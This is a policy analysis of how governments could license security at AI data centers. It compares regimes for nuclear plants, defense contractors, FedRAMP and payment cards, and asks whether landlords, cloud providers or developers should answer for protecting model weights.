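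Investors who want only a financial return can sometimes own part of a nuclear plant without being on its license. In 1985 Public Service Company of New Mexico sold some of its share of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona to institutional investors and leased it back. The NRC allowed the deal on condition that the new owners exercise no control over the licensees, directly or indirectly. Regulators could likewise avoid treating a purely financial owner, such as a real-estate fund, as if it ran the site. This works only if the investors exercise no control, so someone has to check the contract for powers that they could use later.

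Co-ownership also raises the question of who pays if one owner fails. Under a 1997 NRC policy statement, each owner was normally responsible only for its own share of the costs. In highly unusual situations, however, the NRC could make an owner with more than a tiny stake cover another's default if public safety required it. Owners dislike this because a utility with 10% of a plant could have to pay much more than 10% of the costs. The NRC's concern is that, without this option, there might be no money to guard the reactor.

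The operator may hire contractors for almost anything, including its guard force. The NRC's quality-assurance rules let a licensee delegate the work but require it to "retain responsibility". The NRC can also act directly against a contractor or its employees for deliberate misconduct.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had this arrangement in 2007, when a guard secretly filmed colleagues sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut, but the operator, Exelon, was responsible for security. Months before the video appeared, the NRC had received a letter about sleeping guards and passed the complaint to Exelon, whose own inquiry did not confirm it. The NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine against Exelon, which replaced Wackenhut with its own guards.

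Because Exelon was clearly responsible, the NRC knew whom to penalize and Exelon had the power to change the guard force. But this may also have encouraged the NRC to refer the complaint to Exelon, which had the most to lose from confirming it. A developer would have the same problem if it asked its cloud provider to investigate the provider's own technicians.

A reactor operator controls nearly everything inside its fence and can enter any room or dismiss any contractor. Colossus was similar when only Grok ran there. At Abilene, OpenAI can't dismiss Crusoe, and Crusoe can't see what OpenAI's software does. If either company had to answer for the other, it would have a reactor operator's responsibility without the same authority.

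### Defense contractors: the customer answers for its suppliers

American defense contractors often store "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of equipment. To check that they protect it, the Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began putting into new contracts in November 2025. The middle of its three levels has 110 security requirements. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an approved outside assessor, and it can't win the contract without the required status.

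The contractor holds the certification even if other companies run its computers. The rule treats outside providers in two ways:

- A cloud provider that stores or handles the protected information must meet the government's cloud-security standard, known as FedRAMP, at the Moderate level or an equivalent.
- Another kind of provider, such as a firm that manages the contractor's network, doesn't need its own certificate. The assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's assessment.

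In the second case the provider must supply a customer responsibility matrix, which lists the requirements it meets, those the contractor must meet and those they share. The contractor describes the relationship in its security plan, and the assessor can compare the two documents with what the companies do. Nobody compares the separate SOC 2 reports on a cloud provider and its landlord in this way. Subcontractors that receive the information also need the right CMMC status, and each year a senior official at the contractor must affirm that the company still complies.

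A false affirmation can be expensive. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The company admitted that from 2018 to 2022 it used an outside firm to host its email without ensuring that the firm met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. It also reported a security score of 104 out of 110 and did not promptly correct it after a consultant calculated the score as minus 142. The conduct predated CMMC, but the company's contracts already required it to check the email host.

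The companies that perform CMMC assessments also need oversight. In January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing them. If an assessor misses a security gap, both companies are left with a document that makes the gap look closed. It's too early to judge whether certified contractors suffer fewer thefts, because the requirement has been in contracts for less than a year and will take several more years to reach all of them.

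CMMC works by making customers choose their suppliers carefully. A small defense contractor can choose among many email hosts, but only a handful of companies can supply hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and an AI developer that has trained a model on one provider's cluster can't move quickly. The responsibility matrix also covers services, not who owns the building. A provider could fill it in correctly without mentioning its landlord, so an assessor would have to ask who employs the guards.

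### FedRAMP: inheriting someone else's guards

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets US agencies reuse one security review and authorization of a cloud service. An independent assessor tests the service against a standard set of controls, more than 300 at the Moderate level. Each agency must still decide whether to use the service and must secure its own part of the system.

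The provider fills in a matrix that assigns each control to itself, the customer or both. Customers inherit the controls that the provider has fully met, as they do under Amazon's shared-responsibility model, and can pass them on to their own customers. For example, a software company that builds a product on Amazon's government cloud can extend Amazon's physical protection to the agency that buys the software. The assessor examines the building once, and the software company and the agency both rely on the result. If a provider uses rented space, its assessor normally has to cover the physical controls there or cite another authorization that does, so the landlord's work is harder to leave out than under a SOC 2 carve-out.

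Inheriting a provider's security controls saves customers much repeated work, but they also inherit the assessor's mistakes and the provider's omissions. The Defense Department builds its own cloud approvals on FedRAMP, but this did not alert it to Microsoft's use of engineers in China.

In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and that one of them was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. The office that runs the program had limited means of making agencies comply.

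A FedRAMP provider sells nearly the same service to many agencies, so they can all use one security review. Frontier developers often rent a site built for them alone, so sharing reviews saves less work. A developer using bare-metal service would also inherit fewer controls from the provider. Shared reviews would still suit the bottom layers well, such as physical security, since two developers that rent space from one landlord depend on the same fence.

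### Payment cards: the supplier has to admit its part

Payment card security relies on contracts rather than government licenses. A shop's contract with its bank requires the shop to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which is maintained by a council that the major card companies founded. If the shop breaks the standard, the card companies can fine the bank, which typically passes the cost to the shop.

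The current version has unusually specific rules on suppliers. The shop must keep a list of every outside company that handles its card data or could affect the data's security. It must get each supplier to acknowledge its responsibility in a written agreement, and check at least once a year whether the supplier still complies. It must also record which requirements each supplier meets, which the shop meets and which they share. A supplier's certificate of compliance doesn't replace the written acknowledgment, because a company can pass an audit without accepting any duty toward a particular customer.

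The standard also requires the supplier to give the acknowledgment and, when asked, to tell the customer which requirements each of them is responsible for. A colocation company that guards a shop's card servers can come under the standard and may have to put its part in writing for the shop. AI contracts most clearly lack this duty, as nothing comparable obliges a facility owner to tell an AI developer what the owner has agreed to protect.

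No regulator approves how the duties are divided. Larger shops hire an outside assessor, while smaller ones usually fill in a questionnaire. Verizon, which sells such assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organizations it examined had maintained full compliance in 2019, and 43.4% in 2020. These organizations may not be typical, though all of them had hired an assessor.

A list of suppliers that handle sensitive data can leave out a company whose access lets attackers in. In late 2013, hackers entered the network of Target, the American retailer, with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. The contractor used its access for billing and project management and had no role in card payments, so a list of companies that handle card data would not have included it. Target had passed an assessment only weeks earlier. At an AI data center, the cooling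 company is even closer to the valuable machines, and a list based on who handles the model weights would probably leave it out too.

The card industry can accept a steady number of thefts and punish failures afterward because banks can cancel stolen card numbers and refund customers, whereas an AI developer can't cancel stolen model weights. Card contracts also run through a small group of banks and card companies that can shut a shop out of the payment system, while no private body can shut a data-center landlord out of AI.

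### The arrangements side by side

"Penalized" in the table refers to the party that the regulator or contract reaches first when a tenant or supplier fails.

| Arrangement | Who holds the permission | How the parties record the split | Who approves the split | Who is penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, exclusive area | Airport operator | Signed agreement with a map | TSA | Airline; perhaps the airport too |
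| Airport, tenant program | Airport operator | Signed agreement with a map, audits and fines | TSA | Tenant, unless the airport failed to supervise it |
| Port | Owner or operator of the terminal | Declaration signed with the ship | The two signatories; the Coast Guard approves the terminal's plan | Terminal or ship, each for its own duties |
| Chemical plant, until 2023 | Owner or operator, through an approved plan | Site security plan | Department of Homeland Security | Owner or operator |
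| Nuclear plant | Operator and co-owners | The license and the operator's plans | NRC | Operator |
| Defense contractor | Contractor | Provider's matrix and contractor's security plan | Nobody in advance; an assessor reviews it | Contractor |
| FedRAMP | Cloud provider, with each agency approving its own use | Control-by-control matrix | Authorizing agency, after an independent test | Cloud provider, which can lose its authorization |
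| Payment cards | Shop, under its contract with a bank | Written acknowledgments and a list of who meets each requirement | Nobody in advance; larger shops hire an assessor | Bank, which usually charges the shop |

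## Which party should a license bind?

In most of the older industries, whoever runs the site holds the license. Several companies may run an AI data center together, so a government would have to choose which one to license. If the owner of Abilene's buildings held the license and the government withdrew it, OpenAI would lose its computing there even if OpenAI had done nothing wrong. If OpenAI held the license, withdrawing it would stop OpenAI's models, but the same guards and network engineers could go on protecting the next tenant's models.

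### The facility owner

No one can hide or move a data center that draws a gigawatt. The government can find it through land records and grid connections, whereas a developer can copy a model to another site in hours. The owner also tends to stay longer than its tenants. Anthropic, for example, could leave the Colossus sites on 90 days' notice once its fixed periods end, but the fence and the substation would stay.

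The owner normally controls power, cooling, gates and cameras, which matter more once a developer encrypts its weights. A site license would also give the government an address and a contact for each site. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response when someone targets data centers.

One pending bill would put duties on owners, though for environmental reasons. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes fines for data-center "owners and operators" that fail to report their energy and water use. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 25 megawatts and the maximum penalty at $100,000 a day for knowing violations. The law firm expects that companies would have to work out who holds each piece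 of information and divide the reporting by contract. If so, they would also need a contract to divide security duties for the management plane.

The main objection to licensing the owner is that it usually knows little about what its tenants run. A license for frontier computing would apply only if someone trained or ran a frontier model in the building, and a landlord that sees the power bill but not the software can only guess whether anyone did. Some owners also operate very little themselves. Ionic Digital mostly collects rent in Ward County, and the Blue Owl funds that hold most of the Abilene venture are real-estate investors.

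Making such a company answer for every theft could also backfire. If the owner could lose its license because someone stole an Oracle administrator's password, it would have good reason to demand access to Oracle's systems to check them. That would let another company's employees get near the weights. An owner's license should cover only what the owner controls, and where another firm runs the site, that facility operator should hold the license instead.

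### The cloud provider

The cloud provider owns the servers and normally runs the management plane, which offers the easiest way around a developer's defenses. Few providers are also large enough to matter, and each may serve several developers, so a regulator could improve the protection of many models by supervising a few companies.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made the most detailed case for putting duties on this party. They proposed that governments use "compute providers", companies that supply computing for AI, as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Governments already use banks this way to detect money laundering, and airlines to check passengers. A compute provider would have four roles:

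- As a securer, it protects the premises, hardware and network that hold the customer's model.
- As a record keeper, it keeps information about who its largest customers are and how much computing they use.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their use of the machines matches what they told the government.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules.

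Record keeping, verification and enforcement are ways of policing the developer. Only the securer role protects the weights.

The proposal relies mostly on information that providers already have. Billing records show how many machines a customer rents, and network traffic and power use can help show whether it is training a large model or answering users' questions. A provider could not check finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for providers to keep records and cut off accounts, but they were more cautious about security. Providers' existing measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also did its part, but not persistent experts with ample resources.

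Heim and colleagues also suggested that governments might license providers, as they do the operators of other critical infrastructure. One option was to tie security rules to a license to buy specialized AI chips, which would be fairly easy to enforce because few companies sell them. At Abilene, the license requirement would apply to Oracle, which supplies the chips, and not to the building's owner.

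The market has since exposed some weak points in this scheme. Heim and colleagues made companies that "own and operate data centers" responsible for the guards and locks. But CoreWeave rents nearly all of its buildings, so a license for compute providers would bind its landlords only through its leases. It may also be unclear who the provider is when a developer rents from Microsoft and Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, since both companies supply the computing.

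In colocation, or on a developer's own campus, there may be no separate cloud provider. To cover these cases, Heim and colleagues count a company that supplies its own computing as a provider. That closes a loophole, but the government then licenses the developer itself as the provider, with no intermediary between the developer and the regulator.

Heim and colleagues worried that a provider and a developer with close financial ties might collude on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress. They proposed outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and rules to keep the two independent. The problem at Colossus is the opposite, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google. As an enforcer, it could cut off a rival on suspicion of a violation, and as a verifier, it would have an official reason to study the rival's workload. Either role would need a right of appeal to someone other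 than SpaceX.

Little of the scheme exists today. Heim and colleagues wanted to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report very large computing clusters and called for cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The idea of checking customers has returned only in a November 2026 export rule, which concerns customers from China and other restricted countries and was not written to protect weights.

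### The developer

The developer knows which files are the weights, where the copies are and what a thief could do with them. It may hold the decryption keys, and it chooses its hosts. It also takes part in every arrangement, including those with no landlord or no cloud provider.

Most American proposals for strict rules choose the developer:

- Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, outlined three ways to enforce security standards. All three would bind AI developers.
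- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a set amount of computing submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, is meant to provide federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
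- Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report how they prevent the theft of model weights and recertify the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Their bill also covers a large contractor that uses another company's frontier model, so it could reach some companies that are not developers.

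The mandatory version in Mitch and colleagues' report comes closest to a license. A developer would register its model, submit a security plan and accept inspections and government attempts to break in. A new institute in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could suspend the developer's operations. Mitch and colleagues rated this option highest for security and lowest for limiting costs to industry. The ratings are judgments based on interviews and case studies of seven existing regimes.

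The case studies included the rules for nuclear and chemical plants, where the government approves security at a particular site. In the AI version, the developer would submit the security plan. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to describe buildings it doesn't own or run, and inspectors would need Crusoe to let them in.

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) supported licenses for both developers of highly capable models and operators of the data centers that run them. As in NIST's draft, "operator" could mean either the cloud provider or the company that runs the building.

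Licensing the developer has an obvious weakness, because the developer often has no contract with the landlord and so no right to inspect the building. A developer has little power to demand that right by refusing to rent without it, since computing has been so scarce that Anthropic rents from a direct competitor. The licensing rule could give developers more power, because a host would know that they could not lawfully use its site without the right. That works best if every large developer needs the same terms, since otherwise the host can wait for a less demanding tenant.

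A developer also has little reason to expose its host's failures. If OpenAI told the regulator that Abilene's doors were insecure, it could lose the use of its own computers. Several developers may rent at the same site. Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's own Grok team could each hold a license covering the same guards, who would then have three security plans to follow and possibly three different sets of demands.

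### Would contracts and liability be enough?

A government might decide not to bind anyone in advance. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that are very expensive to train, and their lawyers know the sites better than a regulator would. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) makes the classic argument that if companies can bargain cheaply, they will arrange for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost to do it, whichever of them the law holds liable. For example, the developer could pay the data-center owner for better guards.

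Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that when bargaining is difficult, a court should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later restated the test so that a court need not calculate the costs itself, only decide which party was better placed to weigh them and act on the result.

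The test works well for some failures. If a cloud provider dismisses a technician without telling the landlord, the provider could have prevented the break-in with one email. The test works less well when one company has the knowledge and another has the control. OpenAI knows how much its weights are worth and could judge how many guards they justify, but Crusoe runs the building, so neither company can both weigh the costs and act on the result.

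Liability has bigger problems with stolen weights:

- The victims may be outsiders. If a terrorist group used a stolen model to attack a city, the people harmed would have had no part in the contracts.
- The loss may be larger than the companies can pay. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to worry about the second half of the damage.
- The theft may stay secret. A lawsuit needs someone to notice the loss and trace it to a door or a password.

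Congress is considering the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither is aimed at a host that lets someone steal the agent's weights.

Some proposals are softer than a license. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. It would oversee safety standards for frontier development, so it would presumably need separate members or rules for data-center owners. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that governments focus on incentives for data-center operators to adopt better security. Incentives would suit an owner that now gains little from hiring better guards, but the owner could decline them.

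Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind the seven regimes they studied had stepped in because they thought market forces alone were insufficient. This doesn't prove that AI needs a license, since it only shows what regulators believed. But the case for contracts is strongest when the companies that sign them bear the losses, and if model weights are stolen, much of the harm could fall on others.

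### Does one good layer protect the weights?

If a government issues licenses, it has to decide whether binding one company is enough. That depends on whether an attacker needs to defeat one layer of defense or all of them.

Suppose a site has three layers: the building, the computers and the developer's own systems. A failure in any layer is enough to lose the model weights, and each layer independently has a 3% chance of failing in a year. The chance that none fails is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91.3%, so the risk of theft is 8.7%. If a license makes one company cut its layer's risk to 0.5%, the total falls only to 6.4%, because the other two layers still have a 3% risk each. If all three companies reach 0.5%, the total is 1.5%.

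Next suppose that an attacker must defeat all three layers in turn, and that a determined attempt has a 30% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If a license that binds only one company cuts the chance of getting past its layer to 5%, the overall chance falls by five-sixths, to 0.45%.

| Layers improved | Any one failure is enough (risk per year) | Attacker must beat all three (risk per attempt) |
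|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| One | 6.4% | 0.45% |
| Two | 4.0% | 0.075% |
| All three | 1.5% | 0.0125% |

Real sites have both kinds of risk. On ordinary servers, whoever controls the management plane may be able to read the weights. Confidential computing reduces that risk, which makes it easier to justify licensing the developer alone. At Abilene, the developer probably can't use it yet.

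The second column also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a state recruiting a technician with both a badge and an administrator's account, defeats all three at once. The total risk with one improved layer would be about 1.4% instead of 0.45%, and spending on separate layers could not bring it below 1%. Such an event is easier to imagine at Colossus than at Abilene, because one company employs both the guards and the administrators at Colossus.

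Economists have studied both situations. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so nobody gains from building higher than the lowest neighbor. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort fails less badly here than with most shared goods, because people who neglect the wall also hurt themselves.

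That holds if everyone on the island has about the same amount to lose. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied the idea to computer systems whose users have different stakes. When reliability depends on the weakest link, the party with the smallest benefit relative to its cost determines how reliable the system is for everyone, and adding more parties makes the system less reliable.

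At a leased AI site, the party to bind is probably the facility owner. Suppose a theft in the first case would do $10 billion of harm. Cutting one layer's risk from 3% to 0.5% would then be worth about $235 million a year. But if the lease capped the owner's liability at a hypothetical $50 million, the same improvement would save the owner only about $1.2 million a year, enough to pay for little more than a few extra guards. So the owner may need a legal minimum more than the developer does, even though the owner's job is simpler.

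When the best defender determines the outcome, Varian instead finds that the party with the most to gain does all the work. Encryption could have this effect in a data center. A landlord who hears that the model weights are encrypted might reasonably conclude that cameras matter less, even though chip makers exclude many physical attacks from their security promises.

### All of them, or one for the rest?

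Licensing all three companies would set a minimum security standard for every layer, and the regulator could act directly against whichever company failed to meet it. It would also duplicate work, with three applications and three sets of inspectors, and lead to arguments over shared systems. The regulator could also find it harder to tell who was at fault when each company had a license and a plan that mentioned the others.

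Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why sharing the blame works badly. When people produce something together and nobody can observe each person's effort, no way of dividing the full result among them gives everyone the right incentive. Anyone who works harder does all of the extra work but receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose that the improvement worth $235 million a year at the invented site costs $100 million. It is worth buying, but if the three companies split the loss from a theft equally, the one that pays for it saves only about $78 million, so none of them buys it and the site stays at 8.7%.

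Holmström's solution was to stop requiring the shares to add up to the total loss. If each company had to pay the full $10 billion after a theft, each would find the improvement worth buying. Together they would pay $30 billion for a $10 billion loss. The extra money has to go to an outsider such as the government, because if one of the three received it, that company would profit from a theft.

Such a penalty would be hard to use. A landlord probably couldn't pay $10 billion, and the rule would ruin a careful company for another company's mistake. Because a theft could ruin all of the companies, they would also have a strong reason to hide it together. The alternative is to measure each company's work separately, through inspections and logs, so that the government can punish the one that failed. Access records at a door are much easier to check than a company's general level of care, which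 is a good argument for licenses with specific duties.

A single lead licensee would avoid shared blame. One company would hold the license and answer to the government for the whole site, as a reactor operator does, and would have to manage the others through contracts. The regulator would read one plan and know whom to call. Calabresi offered a way to choose the lead. He argued that when it isn't clear who can prevent an accident most cheaply, the cost should fall on the "best briber", the party that can most easily pay or persuade the others to prevent it.

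The best lead is not always the same kind of company. At Abilene it is Oracle, because Oracle has contracts with both the joint venture and OpenAI, which have none with each other. By the same test, it is SpaceX at Colossus. In colocation it is the developer, which signs the lease and owns the machines.

A lead licensee would still have problems:

- It might answer for companies it can't control. Oracle can't dismiss Crusoe's guards, and it can't change how OpenAI manages its employees' passwords.
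- It would have a reason to keep quiet about its partners' failures, because the government would treat them as its own.
- It might be short of money. A young neocloud with heavy debts could win the license, then go bankrupt after the first serious theft.
- At Colossus it would be a competitor of the customers it had to supervise.

The first problem is the most serious for the developer's own layer. A lead licensee that had to answer for OpenAI's password rules would want to inspect OpenAI's internal systems, the access OpenAI most wants to deny its host. Leaving the developer directly answerable for its own accounts and keys would be safer, even where another company is the lead licensee for everything beneath them.

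### License the function, not the type of company

A government could instead license particular functions and bind whichever company performs them. The choices so far classify each company as a landlord, a cloud provider or a developer, but many companies are more than one of these, and their roles differ from site to site.

US export rules show why it matters which party a license binds. For years, the rules controlled who received advanced chips but did not clearly control who used them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that the rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore seemed free to rent them in neighboring countries.

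BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. The rule's main license requirement depends on what the data center does. It applies if someone knows that the chips will give a company based in a restricted country, or owned by one, more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 15,800 points each.

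Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies beyond the direct customer, so using a middleman doesn't avoid it. The rule also counts linked data centers together. The duty can begin long after the chips arrive. If a foreign data center later starts serving a restricted customer, "the owner, operator, or other party making the transfer" must get authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

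That wording covers landlords, cloud providers and resellers without defining any of them. But because it joins the possible applicants with "or", a building's owner and the cloud company inside it could each assume that the other would apply, leaving the same gap as before. In most cases the duty would probably fall on whoever controls the chips, since the rule regulates the chips.

Defining the function late has also caused trouble. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now claims its 2023 rule always banned this kind of rental. Companies that relied on the earlier advice will probably dispute that. According to Katten, the new rule also ended the validated end-user program for data centers. The US government therefore examines more of what foreign sites do for their customers but has lost one way of checking the sites' security.

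A definition based on ownership can also fail when different companies own the buildings and the equipment inside them. A U.S. Senate bill to halt construction of new AI data centers defines such a data center as the buildings, server racks and other fixed equipment on connected sites that the same entity, or entities under common control, own or operate. At Abilene, the joint venture owns the buildings and Oracle owns the racks, so a lawyer could argue that the buildings and the racks are two separate data centers. If a license used the same definition, each part might fall below a size threshold.

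A functional license would start from what a company is able to do. The four functions below are one possible division:

| Function | A company needs this permission if it can | It would not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Let a person into the rooms that hold the servers | Intruders who come in over the network |
| Power and cooling | Cut off or overheat the servers | Copied files |
| Machine control | Restart servers, replace their firmware or redirect their network traffic | A password stolen from the developer |
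| Custody of the weights | Copy the weights or release their decryption key | A door that it had no right to inspect |

The same rule would then fit different sites. At Abilene, Crusoe would need permission for site access and for power and cooling, Oracle for machine control, and OpenAI for custody. At Colossus, SpaceX would need permission for the first three functions and Anthropic for custody. A developer on its own campus would need permission for all four. A real-estate fund that only collects rent would need none, provided that its lease didn't let it send people onto the site. A company couldn't avoid its duties by calling itself a landlord or a technology partner.

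Two companies may be able to perform the same function. Oracle's lease presumably gives it some say over who enters its halls, so both Oracle and Crusoe could need the site-access permission there. The overlap is acceptable if the license lists who controls which doors, but it means the functions don't divide as neatly as the table suggests.

The approach could also cover too many companies. A cooling contractor with remote access can overheat the servers, and a firm that destroys old drives may briefly hold a copy of the weights. Licensing every such contractor would be slow and expensive, and the company in charge of each function could be responsible for its contractors instead. The regulator would need a cut-off, perhaps limiting separate licenses to companies with lasting control over a large share of the site.

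Dividing duties by function also leaves gaps between them. Suppose an attacker enters through Oracle's management network and reaches OpenAI's software. Each company might show that it met its own license conditions, though neither had agreed to monitor traffic between their systems. Someone must be responsible for finding such gaps before an attacker does. This is a much smaller job than answering for everything at the site, and the company with contracts on both sides is well placed to do it.

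The government would also have to learn when a function passes from one company to another. If Microsoft took over Nscale's lease in Ward County, it could control the site before any inspector had visited.

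## How could a license close the gaps between the parties?

A license can close many of the gaps between the companies at a site if it requires them to agree on who does what before model weights arrive, keep the agreement current and rehearse emergencies together. Most of the measures below already exist in some form at airports, ports or defense contractors, and each can fail. The examples assume the cloud provider is the lead licensee, as Oracle would be at Abilene.

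### A matrix that the regulator approves

The companies would first write a responsibility matrix, which the regulator would have to approve before their licenses took effect. For every security task, the matrix would name which party does the work, which checks it, and which answers to the regulator if it isn't done.

Existing tables of security duties are too coarse for a license. Nscale, the neocloud that leases the Ward County site, publishes a table for its customers that puts "Physical infrastructure & data center" in a single row and assigns it to Nscale. That may be enough for a customer, but a regulator would want separate rows for guards, cameras, cooling controls and deliveries, because different companies may handle them.

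*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of rows. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier data centers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft builds on NIST's general catalog of security controls, one of which requires purchase contracts to identify who is responsible for security. But most of the draft's requirements address a single "organization". For example, the chief security officer or the site security manager can accredit a facility, and at Abilene three or four companies could each have someone with one of those titles.

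Two rules would make the matrix harder to fudge. The company accountable for a task must be able to do it or order someone else to do it, and whoever checks the task must not work for the company that does it.

The regulator could still approve a bad matrix, because its staff may not know enough about cluster networks to notice a missing row. A company that fails in its duties could then defend itself by pointing out that the government accepted its plan, so the license should state that approval doesn't excuse a failure.

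### Tasks that nobody listed

No matrix will be complete, because new equipment brings new tasks. A default rule would give any unlisted task to the company that controls the equipment involved, or to the lead if several companies control it. This rule would clearly have made IBM responsible for rewriting the firmware of returned servers in 2019.

The default also gives the companies a reason to write a better matrix. The lead benefits whenever another company accepts a task in writing, so it will look for tasks the matrix omits. The other companies will object to tasks they can't perform, and the regulator will hear about these disagreements before anything goes wrong.

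On its own, the rule only assigns blame afterward, because companies can't perform a task that none of them has thought of. Any company that discovers an unlisted task should have to report it and add a row. Companies might also write broad rows, such as "hardware security: cloud provider", so that nothing counts as unlisted. The regulator could reject any row that doesn't name a specific action and the record that would prove it was done.

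### Flow-down clauses and inspections

The contracts have to match the matrix. Mondaq's *Geopolitics, AI, And Data Center Development* describes contracts as a key tool for dividing responsibilities among operators, large cloud companies and tenants while regulation remains uncertain. A license could require each contract at the site to include a flow-down clause, which passes the relevant duties to the next company. Thiergart and colleagues want these clauses to reach subcontractors, and want companies to investigate even fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.

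A security duty can be lost or weakened at each contract it passes through. At Abilene, a duty might have to pass from OpenAI to Oracle, then to the joint venture, then to Crusoe, and finally to a guard company. If each of those four contracts had a 90% chance of passing the duty on unchanged, the chance of it reaching the guard company intact would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A landlord could also argue that it isn't a subcontractor.

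A short agreement signed by all the companies would avoid both problems. It would attach the matrix and let each company enforce the duties assigned to the others, so OpenAI could require Crusoe to fix a door without going through Oracle. The owner would probably refuse unlimited liability to a company that pays it no rent, so the agreement could leave financial terms to the existing contracts and cover only performance, information and access.

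Access should include inspections of the landlord's part of the site. According to Mondaq's *Structuring The Next Generation Of Data Centre Tenant Agreements*, leases now routinely let tenants audit where their data is held, which is a narrower right than inspecting the guards or the cooling controls. Under a license, the regulator and an outside assessor could enter every company's part of the site, and confidentiality clauses could not keep the results from the regulator or from any company whose protection depends on them.

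A landlord may refuse or delay an inspection. The US export rule of November 2026 deals with a similar problem. If a foreign data center won't provide information about its customers, Katten explains, the chip supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the matter first. A license could likewise count a refused inspection as a failed one. Inspections also bring risks because they put more people near the servers, so inspectors would need the same escorts as repair technicians.

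### No weights before approval

Nobody could load covered weights until the regulator approved the agreement. Covered weights are the weights of models above a threshold that the government sets. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide which models need the strictest protection. That is reasonable in a voluntary standard, but a licensee could escape the rule by setting a high threshold.

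Model weights cannot be stopped at a physical checkpoint as cargo can, but encryption can control which sites are able to use them. The developer can withhold the decryption key from any site without an approval on file, and the regulator can check the key server's log to see whether it did. Without encryption, the regulator would have to rely on the provider's network records and the developer's own statements.

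Training is another problem because it creates the weights inside the building, so nobody loads them. The rule therefore also has to apply to the start of any training run large enough to produce a covered model.

At Anthropic's initial rate, a 30-day wait for approval would waste $1.25 billion of rent. The regulator could avoid most of this waste by reviewing the site during construction, which took about 15 months for the first phase at Abilene, and leaving only the tenant's own rows until the end. It would also need a deadline, or companies would press it to approve whatever they had submitted.

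### Notice of changes

An approved matrix goes out of date when a company sells the building, replaces the operator or brings in another tenant. The license could require 60 days' notice of planned changes, notice within 24 hours of unplanned ones, and new approval before a different company performs a licensed function.

The new owner also has to know about the duty. The November export rule's authorization requirement applies even if a data center's current owner had no part in the original shipment. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must tell recipients that this requirement exists and that the company using or transferring the chips must get the license. A site license could work the same way. The seller would have to give the buyer the matrix, and the buyer would be bound from the first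 day.

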